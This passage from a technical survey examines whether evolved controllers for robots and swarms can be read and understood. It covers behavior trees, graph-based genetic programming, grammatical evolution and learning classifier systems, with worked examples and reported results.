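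Two robots side by side did much better. In the simulations, they could push the frisbee steadily together, which neither could do alone. Jones and colleagues looked at the simulated paths to see why. When the frisbee veered to one side, one of the robots spent more time in B2, which turned the robots and the frisbee back toward the target.

This cooperation also depends on the collision-avoidance routine, which usually makes a robot turn on the spot when it senses another robot within about 3 cm. People wrote this routine, and every robot runs it before anything else. It is one of the nine nodes, but the formulas for B1 and B2 omit it, so they don't contain enough information to derive the stable pushing. The researchers discovered the pushing by running simulations rather than by deriving it from the full tree, and used what they had learned from reading to explain it.

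Jones also compared the evolved tree with a simpler one that only drives forward and avoids collisions. Two robots running the simpler tree, starting side by side behind the frisbee, also pushed it steadily, but only in the direction they were already facing. When they ran the evolved tree, they turned the frisbee toward the target end.

Simulations with different numbers of robots showed a similar pattern. A lone robot had an average fitness of 0.039. Fitness grew faster than the number of robots up to seven robots, then leveled off at around 0.3. Jones and colleagues see this as evidence of emergent cooperation. It also reflects the lone robot's low fitness, which leaves more room for such growth.

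They next tried to fix the lone robot's weakness by changing the four numbers in the tree:

| | Evolved | Tuned by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways factor in B1 | 6.55 | 2 |
| Forward factor in B1 | −20.7 | −48 |
| Turning angle in B2 | 39° | 70.3° |
| Pull toward the frisbee in B2 | 12.3 | 48 |
| Fitness of one robot | 0.039 | 0.12 |
| Fitness of the swarm | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The formula for B1 shows why this helps. With the new numbers, a robot that is 10° off course steers less than half a degree further off, instead of 3°. The swarm's fitness rose by about 10%, measured over 1,000 simulations, but the researchers report no test of the tuned tree on real robots. Jones notes in the thesis that the tuned swarm's performance also no longer grew faster than the number of robots, because a single robot now did fairly well alone.

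The Bristol team presents this improved tree as a benefit of readable controllers. It shows that reading a controller can guide a useful change, but the researchers aimed that change at the behavior of one robot. An automatic search over the same four numbers might also have found the change.

The thesis also includes a tree from the other two robots in the same run that is harder to read correctly. The software that runs the trees lets only one node set the robot's goal in each tick. At the start of each tick, it sets the goal to NaN ("not a number"), which it treats as unset. One node in this tree uses the unset goal in a calculation and stores the result as the new goal. Any calculation with NaN gives NaN, so the goal still counts as unset and a later node can set it. As a result, a robot facing the frisbee alternates between two goals from one tick to the next. A reader could predict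 this only by knowing how the software marks an unset goal.

In another case, Jones did predict the group's behavior from reading a controller, the one from the run that did best on the real robots, with a fitness of 0.24. Under this controller, a robot drives to the end of the arena opposite the target if it sees no frisbee and has no neighbors within half a meter. If it has neighbors, it turns on the spot. Jones inferred that robots without a view of the frisbee should tend to gather at that end and turn until they see it.

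Jones illustrated this with a simulated robot approaching parked robots. Near one parked robot, it turned slightly and stopped. Near two, it kept turning until it saw the frisbee, then drove to it and pushed it. The test confirms what the tree makes one robot do, but not whether a moving swarm would gather, because the neighbors were parked.

### An evolved tree on a flying robot

Engineers have also adjusted an evolved tree by hand and tested it on a physical robot. In *Behavior Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2016) used the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing aircraft with a 4-gram stereo camera, which had to find a window and fly through it. The evolved tree succeeded in 88% of simulated flights. On the real aircraft, the adjusted tree succeeded in 54% of flights, compared with 46% for a controller designed and tuned by hand.

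Scheper and colleagues argue that the tree was easier to understand and adapt than a neural network would have been. Their task involved only one aircraft, so they could adjust its behavior without predicting how several would affect each other.

### Trees and state machines built from the same parts

The Brussels group tested whether behavior trees work better than state machines when everything else is the same. In *Behavior Trees as a Control Architecture in the Automatic Modular Design*, Kuckling, Ligot and colleagues introduced Maple, an AutoMoDe method that uses the same twelve parts and search algorithm as Chocolate but arranges the parts in a behavior tree.

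AutoMoDe's behaviors were not a good fit for behavior trees. A simple robot can't tell when it has finished moving toward its neighbors, for example, so the behaviors always return running. Kuckling and colleagues explain that if a sequence contains two of these behaviors, the first returns running at every tick and the second never starts. A selector gets stuck in the same way. Engineers normally use behavior trees for plans such as "do this, then that" or "try this, and if it fails, try that", which only work if actions can return success or failure.

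Maple gets around this by putting a condition before each behavior. A tree for collecting food could look like this:

```
sequence with memory
 ├─ selector
 │    ├─ is the floor black?        (food)
 │    └─ explore
 └─ selector
      ├─ is the floor white?        (nest)
      └─ move toward the light
```

The robot explores until it reaches black floor. The first selector then returns success, and the sequence moves on to the second, which moves the robot toward the light until it reaches white floor. On the next tick, the tree starts again from the top. Maple allows up to four such selectors. The tree is much like a state machine whose states form a ring, each with only one outgoing transition, whereas Chocolate allows up to four per state.

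Ligot compared the two methods in simulation with six search budgets, from 500 to 200,000 simulations, producing 20 controllers with each method at each budget. When robots had to collect food, Maple did significantly better with 5,000 simulations and Chocolate with 200,000. When they had to gather on one of two black spots, Maple did better with 1,000 and 5,000 simulations, and the methods were about equal with larger budgets. Maple has fewer possible controllers to search, so it finds good ones sooner, but it cannot produce some of the best ones.

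The food task shows a limitation of Maple, whose trees allow only one condition to end a behavior. With 200,000 simulations, Chocolate found state machines that kept robots searching the gray floor, where the food was, and sent them straight back out if they wandered into the white nest. This strategy needs two conditions, because exploring has to end on either black or white floor.

Ligot also tried five other tree layouts, and none beat Maple on both tasks. One layout let the search put "not" before a condition. A person can use this to write "explore until the floor is not gray", but the search did not find this solution within 50,000 simulations. In another layout, each behavior returned success at random, with a probability that the search could adjust. This made the controllers worse at collecting food. Because the success was random, it did not indicate to the rest of the tree whether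 the robot had finished its task.

Some of these trees are also confusing to read. In four of the five layouts, most of the trees for gathering on a black spot had no "stop" behavior, yet the robots stopped there, because a robot stands still when a tick doesn't reach any action.

Maple and Chocolate performed about equally well on the physical e-pucks, so the choice between trees and state machines mattered little there. The study did not measure which form people find easier to read. A Maple tree is easy to follow because it is a short list of steps, but a ring-shaped state machine with the same steps would be about as easy.

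Other actions fit trees better. On the kilobots, "move forward" returned success after one tick, so a sequence could continue to the next step. But even with well-chosen actions, a tree has a fixed set of branches. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that behavior trees are readable and modular but often can't cope with changes that no branch covers. Robots can get around this by continuing to evolve the tree, as the Bristol robots do, or by generating a new one, for instance with a language model.

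### Formulas and shared steps

Genetic programming can also produce formulas that turn sensor readings directly into actions. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved such formulas using only recorded data from the system they wanted to control. They trained a model of the system on this data and scored each formula by how well it controlled the model. These formulas did better than ones evolved to imitate an existing controller that worked well but was not interpretable.

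More recent methods store a program as a graph instead of a tree, so that several later steps can use the same intermediate result. The neural network for the light-seeking robot shows how this can help a reader. Its two formulas for the wheel speeds can also take this form:

```
speed = 0.4 − 0.4·P
turn  = 0.3·L − 0.6·P

left wheel  = speed − turn
right wheel = speed + turn
```

These lines give the same wheel speeds as the original six numbers, but the reader can now see from one line that the robot slows down near obstacles, and from another that it drives straight when P is half of L. In the original version, the reader had to subtract one formula from the other to find this out. An evolved program would not have helpful names such as *speed* and *turn*, so the reader would still have to work out what each intermediate result means.

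*Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming* (Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson, 2024) used two graph-based methods. Cartesian genetic programming evolves a numbered set of operations, each of which takes its inputs from the sensors or from earlier operations. Linear genetic programming evolves a list of instructions that store their results in memory slots, where later instructions can use them. Useless code is easy to find in the Cartesian version because an operation has no effect unless a chain of connections leads from it to an output.

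According to the project's code page, *Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, the evolved programs achieved competitive results on eight control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies* (2024), Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson report that these searches can get stuck on mediocre programs and produce fragile ones, so they keep a varied collection of good programs instead of a single best one. Each MuJoCo task involves only one simulated body, so the tasks don't test whether a reader could predict how several robots running the same program would interact.

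## Grammatical evolution of if-then rules

Crossover in genetic programming cuts up the program itself. In grammatical evolution, the search only ever changes a list of whole numbers, and a grammar written by a person turns each list into a program. Here is a small grammar for a robot that collects items:

```
RULE        if CONDITION then ACTION
CONDITION   0: on source    1: holding item
ACTION      0: pick up      1: drop      2: go home
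```

The mapping fills in the blanks from left to right. For each blank it takes the next number in the list, divides it by the number of options, and uses the remainder to pick one.

| List | Condition | Action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 5 mod 2 = 1 | 4 mod 3 = 1 | if holding item then drop |
| 7, 4 | 7 mod 2 = 1 | 4 mod 3 = 1 | if holding item then drop |
| 5, 5 | 5 mod 2 = 1 | 5 mod 3 = 2 | if holding item then go home |
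| 2, 5, 4 | 2 mod 2 = 0 | 5 mod 3 = 2 | if on source then go home |

Changing the 5 to a 7 has no effect, and changing the 4 to a 5 alters only the action. But inserting a 2 in front changes the whole rule, because the 5 that used to pick the condition now picks the action, and the 4 is left over. In a grammar that allows several rules, the 4 would pick the next rule's condition, and every later choice would shift too. Changing a single number can also cause such a shift if the new option has more blanks than the old one, for example two conditions joined by "and".

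A child can have almost the same numbers as its parent and behave quite differently. But the search never produces an illegal program, because mutation and crossover change the numbers, not the program's text. Building a program fails only if the numbers run out before every blank is filled, and the usual remedy is to start again at the beginning of the list.

Samarasinghe, Barlow and colleagues (2022), in *Grammar-based cooperative learning for evolving collective behaviours in multi-agent systems*, used this sensitivity to get a different rule for each of 30 simulated birds from one list of 100 numbers. They started reading the list at a different place for each bird. In their example, the list 2, 4, 3, 1 gives *x* times *y* when read from the first number and *y* plus *y* when read from the second. If the 4 becomes a 9, the results are *y* times *y* and *y* minus *y*, which is always zero.

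### Four robots on a slope

Some leafcutter ants divide their work. One group cuts leaves in a tree and drops the pieces, and another group carries them from the pile to the nest. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, asked whether robots with identical controllers could evolve to do the same. They used GESwarm, a grammatical evolution method that some of them had introduced two years earlier. A rule in its format looks like this (the contents are made up):

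```
if      on source, not holding item
while   moving toward the light or wandering
then    pick up                        with probability 0.9
        start moving away from light   with probability 0.2
```

The "if" part lists preconditions on what the robot senses or remembers. The "while" part lists movement behaviors, and the rule applies only when the robot is carrying out one of them. The three movement behaviors in GESwarm are moving toward the light, moving away from it, and a random walk. The actions are picking up, dropping, switching to another movement behavior, and changing a memory variable, each with a probability that evolution can adjust. Only the first matching rule counted for the light-seeking robot, but a GESwarm robot goes through all its rules in order, so a later rule can undo what an earlier one did.

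The simulated robots had 5,000 seconds to bring items from a source area at the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. They could tell which way was uphill from a light far beyond the source. They drove at 15 cm per second on flat ground but at no more than 1.5 cm per second uphill, so each meter of climbing took over a minute. An item dropped on the slope slid down at a meter per second and stopped in a "cache" area at the foot.

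Ferrante and colleagues first wrote three roles by hand. A dropper stays at the top and drops items down the slope, a collector stays below and carries items from the cache to the nest, and a generalist makes the whole trip. Four robots and three roles allow 15 possible teams, so the researchers tried them all. On the slope, two droppers and two collectors did best, averaging 144 items. In a flat arena of the same size, the best team was four generalists, averaging 120.

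GESwarm then evolved the rules without these roles. Each of the 22 runs lasted 2,000 generations, with 100 candidate controllers per generation. The search tested each candidate three times on a team of four identical robots. Fitness was the number of items that reached the nest, with no reward for dividing the work.

In 13 of the 22 runs, the final controller delivered most of its items through more than one robot. No run in the flat arena evolved this. The best evolved controller delivered 135 items on average, compared with 144 for the hand-written team. Ferrante and colleagues report that the difference is not significant, but it only just missed the usual threshold (t = 2.01, where about 2.02 would have been enough). The evolved controller is probably a little worse than the hand-written team, though still impressive for a search that began with controllers that could barely collect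 anything.

The eight best controllers had between 4 and 11 rules each, and 92% of the items they delivered passed through more than one robot. A high percentage does not always mean a useful division of labor. Under two of the weaker controllers, the robots kept dropping items and picking them up again all over the arena, so many items passed through several robots but few reached the nest.

Ferrante and colleagues also ran the evolved rules on teams of 20 robots, five times the original size. One controller went from delivering 103 items to 457, and the eight best delivered 4.4 times as many on average. They enlarged the arena in proportion, so the robots were no more crowded than before. Adding robots to a fixed arena would be a harder test, and the gathering machine would have difficulty with it because it uses a neighbor count.

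### Could a reader have foreseen the split?

In the hand-written version, the three roles draw on a common set of eight rules and differ partly in two memory settings, "stay up" and "stay down". A reader can tell the division of labor from these settings. A robot with "stay up" switched on is a dropper, one with "stay down" switched on is a collector, and one with neither is a generalist.

All four robots run the same evolved rules and have no assigned roles. Ferrante and colleagues describe how the controller from run 2 works. A robot at the source has some chance of heading down to the cache area. On its way toward the source, a robot collects an item from the cache if it comes across one, and otherwise keeps going to the top.

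A careful reader could predict from these rules that the robots would take on different roles depending on the state of the cache. While the cache is full, a robot at the bottom keeps finding items and does not climb, so it works as a collector. When the cache is empty, the robot climbs and becomes a dropper, which fills the cache again. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through the changes that individuals make to their surroundings.

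But this argument relies on facts that are not in the rules. The reader has to know that items slide to the foot of the slope, that the source never runs out and that climbing is ten times slower than driving on the flat. In a flat arena, a dropped item would stay where it fell. The reader would also struggle to predict how many robots end up in each role, because that depends on how fast a dropper fills the cache and how fast a collector empties it.

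Ferrante and colleagues identified the split from plots rather than deriving it from the rules. They plotted the robots' positions over time, averaged over 30 runs, and traced each robot's path in a typical run alongside the number of items in the cache. In the plots, all four robots go to the source first. After 500 to 1,000 seconds, two are pushing items off the top and two are collecting at the bottom. Ferrante and colleagues then used the rules to explain this behavior, much as Jones and colleagues explained the frisbee pushing after watching simulations.

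Three of the eight best controllers used a memory variable that their rules raised or lowered. In principle, this could have produced a response threshold, a mechanism from ant research in which an individual takes up a task once the need for it passes a certain level. By reading the rules, the researchers found that none of the controllers worked this way. A map of the robots' positions could not easily have shown this, because a response threshold and the mechanism the controllers actually used can both lead to two robots at the top and two at the bottom.

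### Simple programs in a swarm that keeps evolving

A grammar can produce behavior trees as well as rules. Neupane and Goodrich, in *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees* (2019), wrote such a grammar for 100 simulated agents that collect food, carry heavy objects together or clear debris from around their nest. Each agent has its own list of numbers and its own tree. Agents exchange lists when they meet, and an agent that has gathered enough of them breeds a new list and switches to the resulting tree.

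The researchers assigned a purpose to each of the four main branches of one evolved food-collecting tree: picking up food, dropping it, exploring, and traveling from the nest to the food. They admit that the tree does not match an individual's ideal behavior. As they describe it, an agent drops its food when there are "some objects near it", which need not include the nest. They also think an expert could read the tree and improve it by changing a few nodes, but they call this a subjective observation.

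Even if they had understood that tree perfectly, they could not have predicted from it how well the swarm would do. Teams with a mixture of evolved trees collected more food than teams of identical agents running a hand-written tree, and also did better than teams of copies of the single fittest agent. To predict what a mixed team will do, a reader needs all the different trees and the number of agents running each.

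The successor, BeTr-GEESE, takes this much further. Neupane and Goodrich (2022), in *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-Style Behavior Trees*, rewrote the grammar so that every action comes with a check of whether its goal has already been met and, usually, a check of whether the action is possible:

```
selector
 ├─ already carrying food?
 └─ sequence
      ├─ is this food carryable?
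      └─ pick it up
```

This structure also simplifies the fitness score, so nobody has to write a new formula for each task. An agent earns a point when a goal check succeeds and another when its whole tree succeeds, and it loses two when it violates a constraint. It gets extra credit for exploring and for having a varied tree.

Neupane and Goodrich counted a run as successful if the swarm moved more than 80% of the food or debris within 12,000 steps. BeTr-GEESE succeeded in 75% of 64 runs, compared with 9.3% for the 2019 method. But the swarm succeeded only while it was evolving. When the researchers made 100 copies of the fittest agent at the end, the copies failed at both tasks. A mixture of the fittest agents brought in less than 1% of the food.

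Collecting food takes at least four steps: finding it, picking it up, returning to the nest and dropping it. But of the 3,235 different programs that evolved, 97.8% contained only one subtree of the kind shown above. An agent completes the task by changing programs along the way. It picks up food with one program and drops it with another, which it has bred from lists received from its neighbors.

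These are some of the easiest evolved controllers to read, since most do just one thing. However, reading them explains very little about the swarm. Someone who read all 100 programs at one moment would know what each agent was about to do, but not which program it would be running a few hundred steps later.

To find out how the switching works, Neupane and Goodrich (2024), in *Resilient swarm behaviors via online evolution and behavior fusion*, mapped where agents adopted each kind of program. Agents adopted programs for picking up and dropping in clusters around the food and the nest, and programs for traveling in bands between them. Agents tend to meet where a particular program is useful, and they pass it on there.

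How well this works depends on settings outside the agents' programs. The swarm does well when agents exchange lists in more than 80% of their encounters. Agents keep old programs for too long if they exchange lists in fewer than 60% of encounters or have to collect too many lists before breeding.

Neupane and Goodrich then disturbed the swarm in four ways and recorded how likely it was to succeed and how soon it reached 80%. Performance changed little when they added up to five obstacles or let the agents choose between moving with and without obstacle avoidance. Exchanging lists more often helped, especially with collecting food. Switching off the exchange for 1,000 to 4,000 steps did the most harm, and longer interruptions did more harm than shorter ones. The agents usually finished the job despite the disturbances, but they were slow.

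The researchers wanted agents that stop evolving because constant evolution takes a lot of computing and makes an agent's actions hard to explain. In their solution, Multi-GEESE, each agent first saves the best program it has had for each of five basic actions. A second grammar then combines the saved programs into one tree, with conditions that switch each program on or off. A fixed population of these agents collected more food than fixed populations from the two earlier methods. It coped well with added obstacles but did worse as the researchers enlarged the arena from 100 by 100 squares to 500 by 500.

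A Multi-GEESE tree is less transparent than it looks. A leaf named "Explore" stands for whatever program that agent saved in the first stage, so two agents with identical trees can behave differently. The published grammar also contains a one-word error that reverses a rule. The text describes a sequence, in which a saved program runs only if its "activator" condition holds, but the printed grammar has a selector, which would run the program only if the condition failed.

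### What the grammar leaves out

Whoever writes the grammar chooses the words that the evolved programs can contain, which largely determines how readable they look. GESwarm's conditions include whether the robot is in the source, slope, cache or nest area, although Ferrante and colleagues stress that their robots had no prior information about how to divide the task. The search therefore did not have to discover that the foot of the slope is a special place, and a reader who finds the word "cache" in a rule can guess what the rule is for. With only raw readings from the ground and light sensors, the same behavior would probably have been harder to evolve and to recognize. The vocabulary alone did not produce the division of labor, since none evolved in the flat arena.

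The grammar also limits which behaviors can evolve. GESwarm has no action for signaling, so its robots could not evolve to call each other to a full cache. Leafcutter ants recruit help this way, using scent trails and vibrations. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that adding a signaling action would probably improve the results.

Larger building blocks help both the search and the reader. Neupane and Goodrich began with 28 very basic behaviors, but useful programs rarely evolved from them. They then reduced the number to 21 by combining some by hand, for instance merging three into "MoveTowards". The new names are easier to understand but, like AutoMoDe's, they hide some code, such as the routine for steering around obstacles in later versions of "MoveTowards".

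In *Automatic Synthesis of Swarm Behavioural Rules from their Atomic Components* (2018), Samarasinghe, Lakshika and colleagues criticize GESwarm because people designed all its conditions, behaviors and actions. They try to reduce this human bias by building rules from smaller parts: "if" statements, measured quantities such as the distance to a neighbor, connectives such as "and", and simple actions. A typical rule is "if the distance to a neighbor is less than 2.5, move away from it".

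Samarasinghe and colleagues tested the method on boids, simulated birds that flock by following three classic rules: steer in the same direction as their neighbors, stay close to them and avoid collisions. Both grammatical evolution and genetic programming produced the desired behaviors. They reported that the grammar produced rules that people could extract and reuse, whereas genetic programming produced groups of actions that worked only in combination.

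The parts still bias the search. The actions include matching a neighbor's velocity, moving toward the center of the flock and moving away from a neighbor, which are close to the three classic flocking rules. The search had to find when to use each action, but the actions themselves were supplied. Samarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that people still choose the parts and write the fitness formulas.

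That paper also compares flocks in which all 30 birds follow the same rules with flocks in which each bird has its own. Shared rules did better when the birds had to learn just one of the three classic behaviors, and individual rules did better at flocking, which combines them.

The individual rules were harder to read. Each bird had only about two to six rules, but a rule can contain nested "if" statements, and these rules had a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of around 100 or more. With shared rules, it averaged below 100. The grammar contains only plain English words, but a person would still have to follow many branches to work out what one bird does, and then repeat this for the other 29.

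## Learning classifier systems

A learning classifier system scores each rule separately and usually keeps adjusting those scores while the robot runs, whereas GESwarm scores a whole rule set at once and fixes the rules before the robots start work. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), John Holland proposed the idea in 1976 and built the first such system with Judith Reitman two years later.

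In the classic form, sensor readings are a string of bits. Each rule has an action and a condition written with 0, 1 and the wildcard #, which matches either bit, so the condition 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. At every step, the system chooses an action by a weighted vote among all the rules that match the current reading. It then uses the reward to adjust the rules that proposed that action. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies two good rules, mixes and mutates the copies, and deletes other rules to make room. If no rule matches, the system makes one from the current reading and replaces some of its bits with #.

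Holland's standard version favored rules that earned high rewards, so a rule could survive by earning a lot in some situations while failing in others. In 1995, Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, which favors rules that predict their reward accurately, even if the reward is small. XCS tries to learn the value of every action in every situation, so its population also contains rules for bad actions.

### One step with three rules

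Suppose the light-seeking robot has three yes-or-no readings: whether an obstacle is close, whether the light is to the left, and whether it is to the right. With an obstacle close and the light to the left, the input is 110. Three rules match it (the numbers are made up):

| Rule | Predicted reward *p* | Average error *ε* | Fitness *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `1##` → spin right | 60 | 5 | 0.5 |
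| 2. `#1#` → curve left | 90 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 3. `11#` → curve left | 20 | 4 | 0.6 |

XCS predicts the reward for each action by averaging over the matching rules that propose it, weighted by fitness:

```
P(action)      = sum of F·p / sum of F

P(spin right)  = 60
P(curve left)  = (0.1·90 + 0.6·20) / (0.1 + 0.6) = 30
```

The robot spins right. Rule 2 predicts the largest reward, but it has little weight because curving toward the light earns a high reward only when nothing is in the way.

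Rule 3's low prediction stops the robot from curving left when an obstacle is close, but the rule is easy to misread as an instruction to do so. Without rule 3, the prediction for curving left would be 90, and the robot would curve left despite the obstacle.

While it is learning, XCS typically picks a random action about half the time. Suppose it tries curving left. The rules that proposed this action now move toward a target, R:

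```
R = reward + γ · (highest P at the next step)
```

The second term, borrowed from a method called Q-learning, gives an action credit for leading to a promising situation. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. XCS then updates each rule in this order:

```
error              ε  ← ε + β·(|R − p| − ε)
prediction         p  ← p + β·(R − p)
accuracy           κ  = 1 if ε < ε₀, otherwise α·(ε/ε₀)^(−ν)
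relative accuracy  κ′ = κ / (sum of κ over the updated rules)
fitness            F  ← F + β·(κ′ − F)
```

With R = 20, β = 0.2, ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, the results are:

| | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30 → 38 | 4 → 3.2 |
| Prediction | 90 → 76 | 20 → 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Fitness | 0.1 → 0.08 | 0.6 → 0.68 |

The prediction for curving left drops from 30 to about 26. Rule 1 stays the same because it proposed a different action.

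The genetic algorithm picks its parents from the rules that proposed the same action. A mutation might turn rule 3's condition into `1##`. If curving left near an obstacle brings the same low reward wherever the light is, the new rule is as accurate as rule 3 but matches more often, so it gets more chances to reproduce and gradually displaces rule 3. Wilson expected this pressure to favor rules that are as general as they can be without losing accuracy.

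### Classifier systems on real robots

In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) connected simulated and real robots to ALECSYS, a classifier system that runs on several processors in parallel. Psychologists use "shaping" to mean training animals in small steps. In robot shaping, a trainer rewards or punishes the robot as it learns. In *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, Dorigo (1995) reports that a small real robot learned to approach a light this way under several conditions of noise and damage.

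In most of these applications, ALECSYS runs several classifier systems, each learning one part of the task, as Shalizi explains in a review of Dorigo and Colombetti's later book. This makes each rule set easier to read, but the reader also has to know how the parts combine. The basic version has no memory, so a sequence of actions works only if each one changes the robot's surroundings enough to trigger the next.

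In *ZCS and TCS learning classifier system controllers on real robots*, Hurst, Bull and Melhuish used ZCS, a simpler predecessor of XCS, to teach a robot to avoid obstacles. Their robot continued each action until an event interrupted it, rather than for a fixed time. A rule that ends in "drive forward" therefore means "drive forward until something changes", so the reader has to know what counts as a change.

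Later work gave up the readable conditions. In *A neural learning classifier system with self-adaptive constructivism for mobile robot control* (Hurst and Bull, 2006), every rule is a neural network whose complexity adjusts during learning. Hurst and Bull tested the system in simulated mazes and then on a mobile robot. They found that the structure of the rules reflected features of the task, so a reader might learn something from the size of a network. But the rules contain no string such as `11#` to read, and one has to run a rule's network to find out when it applies. Bull lists other replacements for the classic condition, including numerical intervals, program trees and fuzzy logic, which vary greatly in readability.

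### Thousands of short rules

Researchers still commonly describe classifier systems as readable. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) argues that the if-then form ensures high interpretability. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) says they are readable because people can trace each prediction back to the rules behind it.

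A trace may be long. In the three-rule example, explaining why the robot spun right takes all three rules and their numbers, and real populations are much larger. Kharbat, Bull and Odeh report in *A New Compaction Algorithm for LCS Rules* that XCS produced more than 2,000 rules for a breast cancer dataset with only 700 cases. They doubt that a cancer specialist could make much use of the rules.

*Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) reports some populations that averaged over 1,900 rules, but argues that they are still readable because only the matching rules take part in a decision. This helps when explaining a single decision afterwards, but predicting what a robot will do requires considering every situation it might meet. Ten yes-or-no readings give 1,024 possible inputs, each with its own set of matching rules.

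One reason for these large populations is that the genetic algorithm keeps adding rules until learning stops, so many have had little time to prove themselves. Rule compaction removes rules after training. Orhand, Collet and colleagues (2023), in *CRACS*, describe Wilson's original method:

1. Sort the rules by a measure of usefulness, such as fitness.
2. Add them one by one to a new set until it performs as well as possible on the training data.
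3. Delete the rules that did not improve performance when added.
4. Where rules overlap, keep the ones that cover the most cases.

A related technique, condensation, stops creating new rules but continues the rest of the learning, so weak rules disappear. Orhand and colleagues cite a data-mining study in which condensation removed about 94% of the rules with very little effect on performance.

Kharbat and colleagues wanted rules that a doctor could use without a computer. Most compacted rule sets still need the weighted vote, and the researchers argue that if a computer has to calculate it, one might as well keep all the rules. Their method runs the vote for each case in the dataset and saves the rule from the winning side with the best record of correct over incorrect matches. This method and an earlier one both removed about 98% of the rules. The new method left an average of 36.7 rules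 with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 44 rules and 98.9% for the earlier one.

These figures come from classifying medical cases, where one wrong answer does not affect the next, whereas a robot's mistake changes the situations it faces afterwards. Bishop and Gallagher (2020), in *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning*, tested compaction on a simulated agent that crosses a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes. They used XCSF, a version of XCS whose rules calculate their predictions with a formula, and allowed up to 5,000 rules, counting duplicates. For every combination of square and action, their method keeps the fittest matching rules and discards the rest, always leaving at least one so that the agent has a prediction.

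When the agent always moved as intended, compaction greatly reduced the number of distinct rules without making its choices any worse. Bishop and Gallagher trained 30 controllers for a harder version in which the agent slipped sideways 10% of the time. A controller passed if it reached the goal 100 times within 150 attempts. All 30 passed before compaction, and 28 passed afterwards.

Some controllers changed much more than the average. One chose the best action on 83% of squares before compaction and on 81% afterwards, yet its average trip grew from 15 steps to 33. Bishop and Gallagher explain that such cases often come from a few squares at the edge of the grid, where the agent keeps pushing against the boundary and advances only when it happens to slip. Another controller improved from 33 steps to 15. An engineer therefore has to test a compacted controller again, even if it chooses the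 same action as the original on almost every square.

Orhand and colleagues introduce CRACS, a method for reducing the number of rules in anticipatory classifier systems, in which each rule also predicts what the robot will sense after acting. A person can use these predictions to compare the chosen action with its alternatives. CRACS works mainly by deleting a rule when a more general and sufficiently reliable rule has the same action and covers all the same situations and effects. In tests on 23 mazes, it reduced the number of rules while preserving the predictions and the ability to solve the mazes.

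A search can evolve small rule sets from the start, as GESwarm does, and score each set as a whole, instead of shrinking a large population. SAMUEL, an early system of this kind, learned to evade missiles in a simulated flight task and succeeded at least 80% of the time when it trained and flew under the same conditions. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2023) introduces a simpler, related system and compares it with XCS on the frozen lake. This system did better than XCS when the agent slipped often, and it needed fewer rules but more computing.

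Recent results on numerical prediction show that rule sets can differ greatly in size. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) reports about 1,900 rules for an uncompacted XCSF on one dataset. SupRB, which selects a small final set, averaged between 5.5 and 45.7 rules depending on the dataset. The paper's own method, KACS, uses rules that are as short as possible because each tests only one number, but it spreads them over many small models that feed into one another. With four inputs there are 45 of these models, and a reader would have to follow all of them to predict one output.

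### A swarm with 100 rules per agent

Smith, Hunjet and colleagues (2019), in *Swarm Behaviour Evolution via Rule Sharing and Novelty Search*, applied the approach to a simulated swarm that relays data between two devices 600 meters or 1 kilometer apart. Some of the test environments contained buildings, a radio jammer or both. Each agent had its own set of 100 grammar-generated rules, such as "if you hold a packet, send it to a neighbor". Evolution ran for up to 500 generations. After each trial, the agents that had helped deliver the fewest packets received rules from more successful ones, along with some new random rules.

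For comparison, a person wrote one list of rules for all the agents to share. The evolved swarms did significantly better in five of the eight settings, including all four with buildings, and did not differ significantly in the other three. In 49.2% of the runs with buildings, the swarm with handwritten rules failed because some agents got stuck and the others, which positioned themselves relative to their neighbors, stopped too. Smith and colleagues had written every rule themselves but did not predict this failure, which they had not seen while developing the rules.

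Some of the evolved swarms also behaved unexpectedly. In one short-range example, the agents reduced radio interference by spreading out sideways instead of forming a line between the two devices, and one agent moved away and sat idle. The researchers found this from a map of the agents' positions.

Even the presence of a rule was weak evidence that it helped. In another experiment, the grammar let agents transmit at half power, a poor choice over long distances. About half of the communication rules used this setting at both the start and the end of evolution, because half-power and full-power rules scored too similarly for selection to separate them. At short range, the half-power rules improved the swarm's performance by reducing interference, but evolution had not favored them there either.

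### Reading rules that keep changing

The agents in this swarm learn the value of each rule while they work. Every value starts at zero, so in its first step an agent picks at random among its matching rules. A person who reads the rules beforehand can list the actions an agent might take in a given situation, but cannot tell which one it will come to prefer. That preference depends on the rewards the agent receives, which depend partly on where the other agents are.

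If XCS keeps learning after deployment, even a reading of the rules that includes all their numbers can soon be out of date. Suppose a wheel jams on the light-seeking robot just after the update in the worked example, so that spinning right no longer gets it away from the obstacle. The robot earns no reward and stays in the same situation, so with γ = 0.7 each attempt lowers rule 1's prediction by 6%. After 14 attempts, which take less than a second and a half at ten steps per second, the prediction has fallen from 60 to about 25. That is just below the 26 for curving left, so the robot changes its action even though the text of all three rules is still the same.

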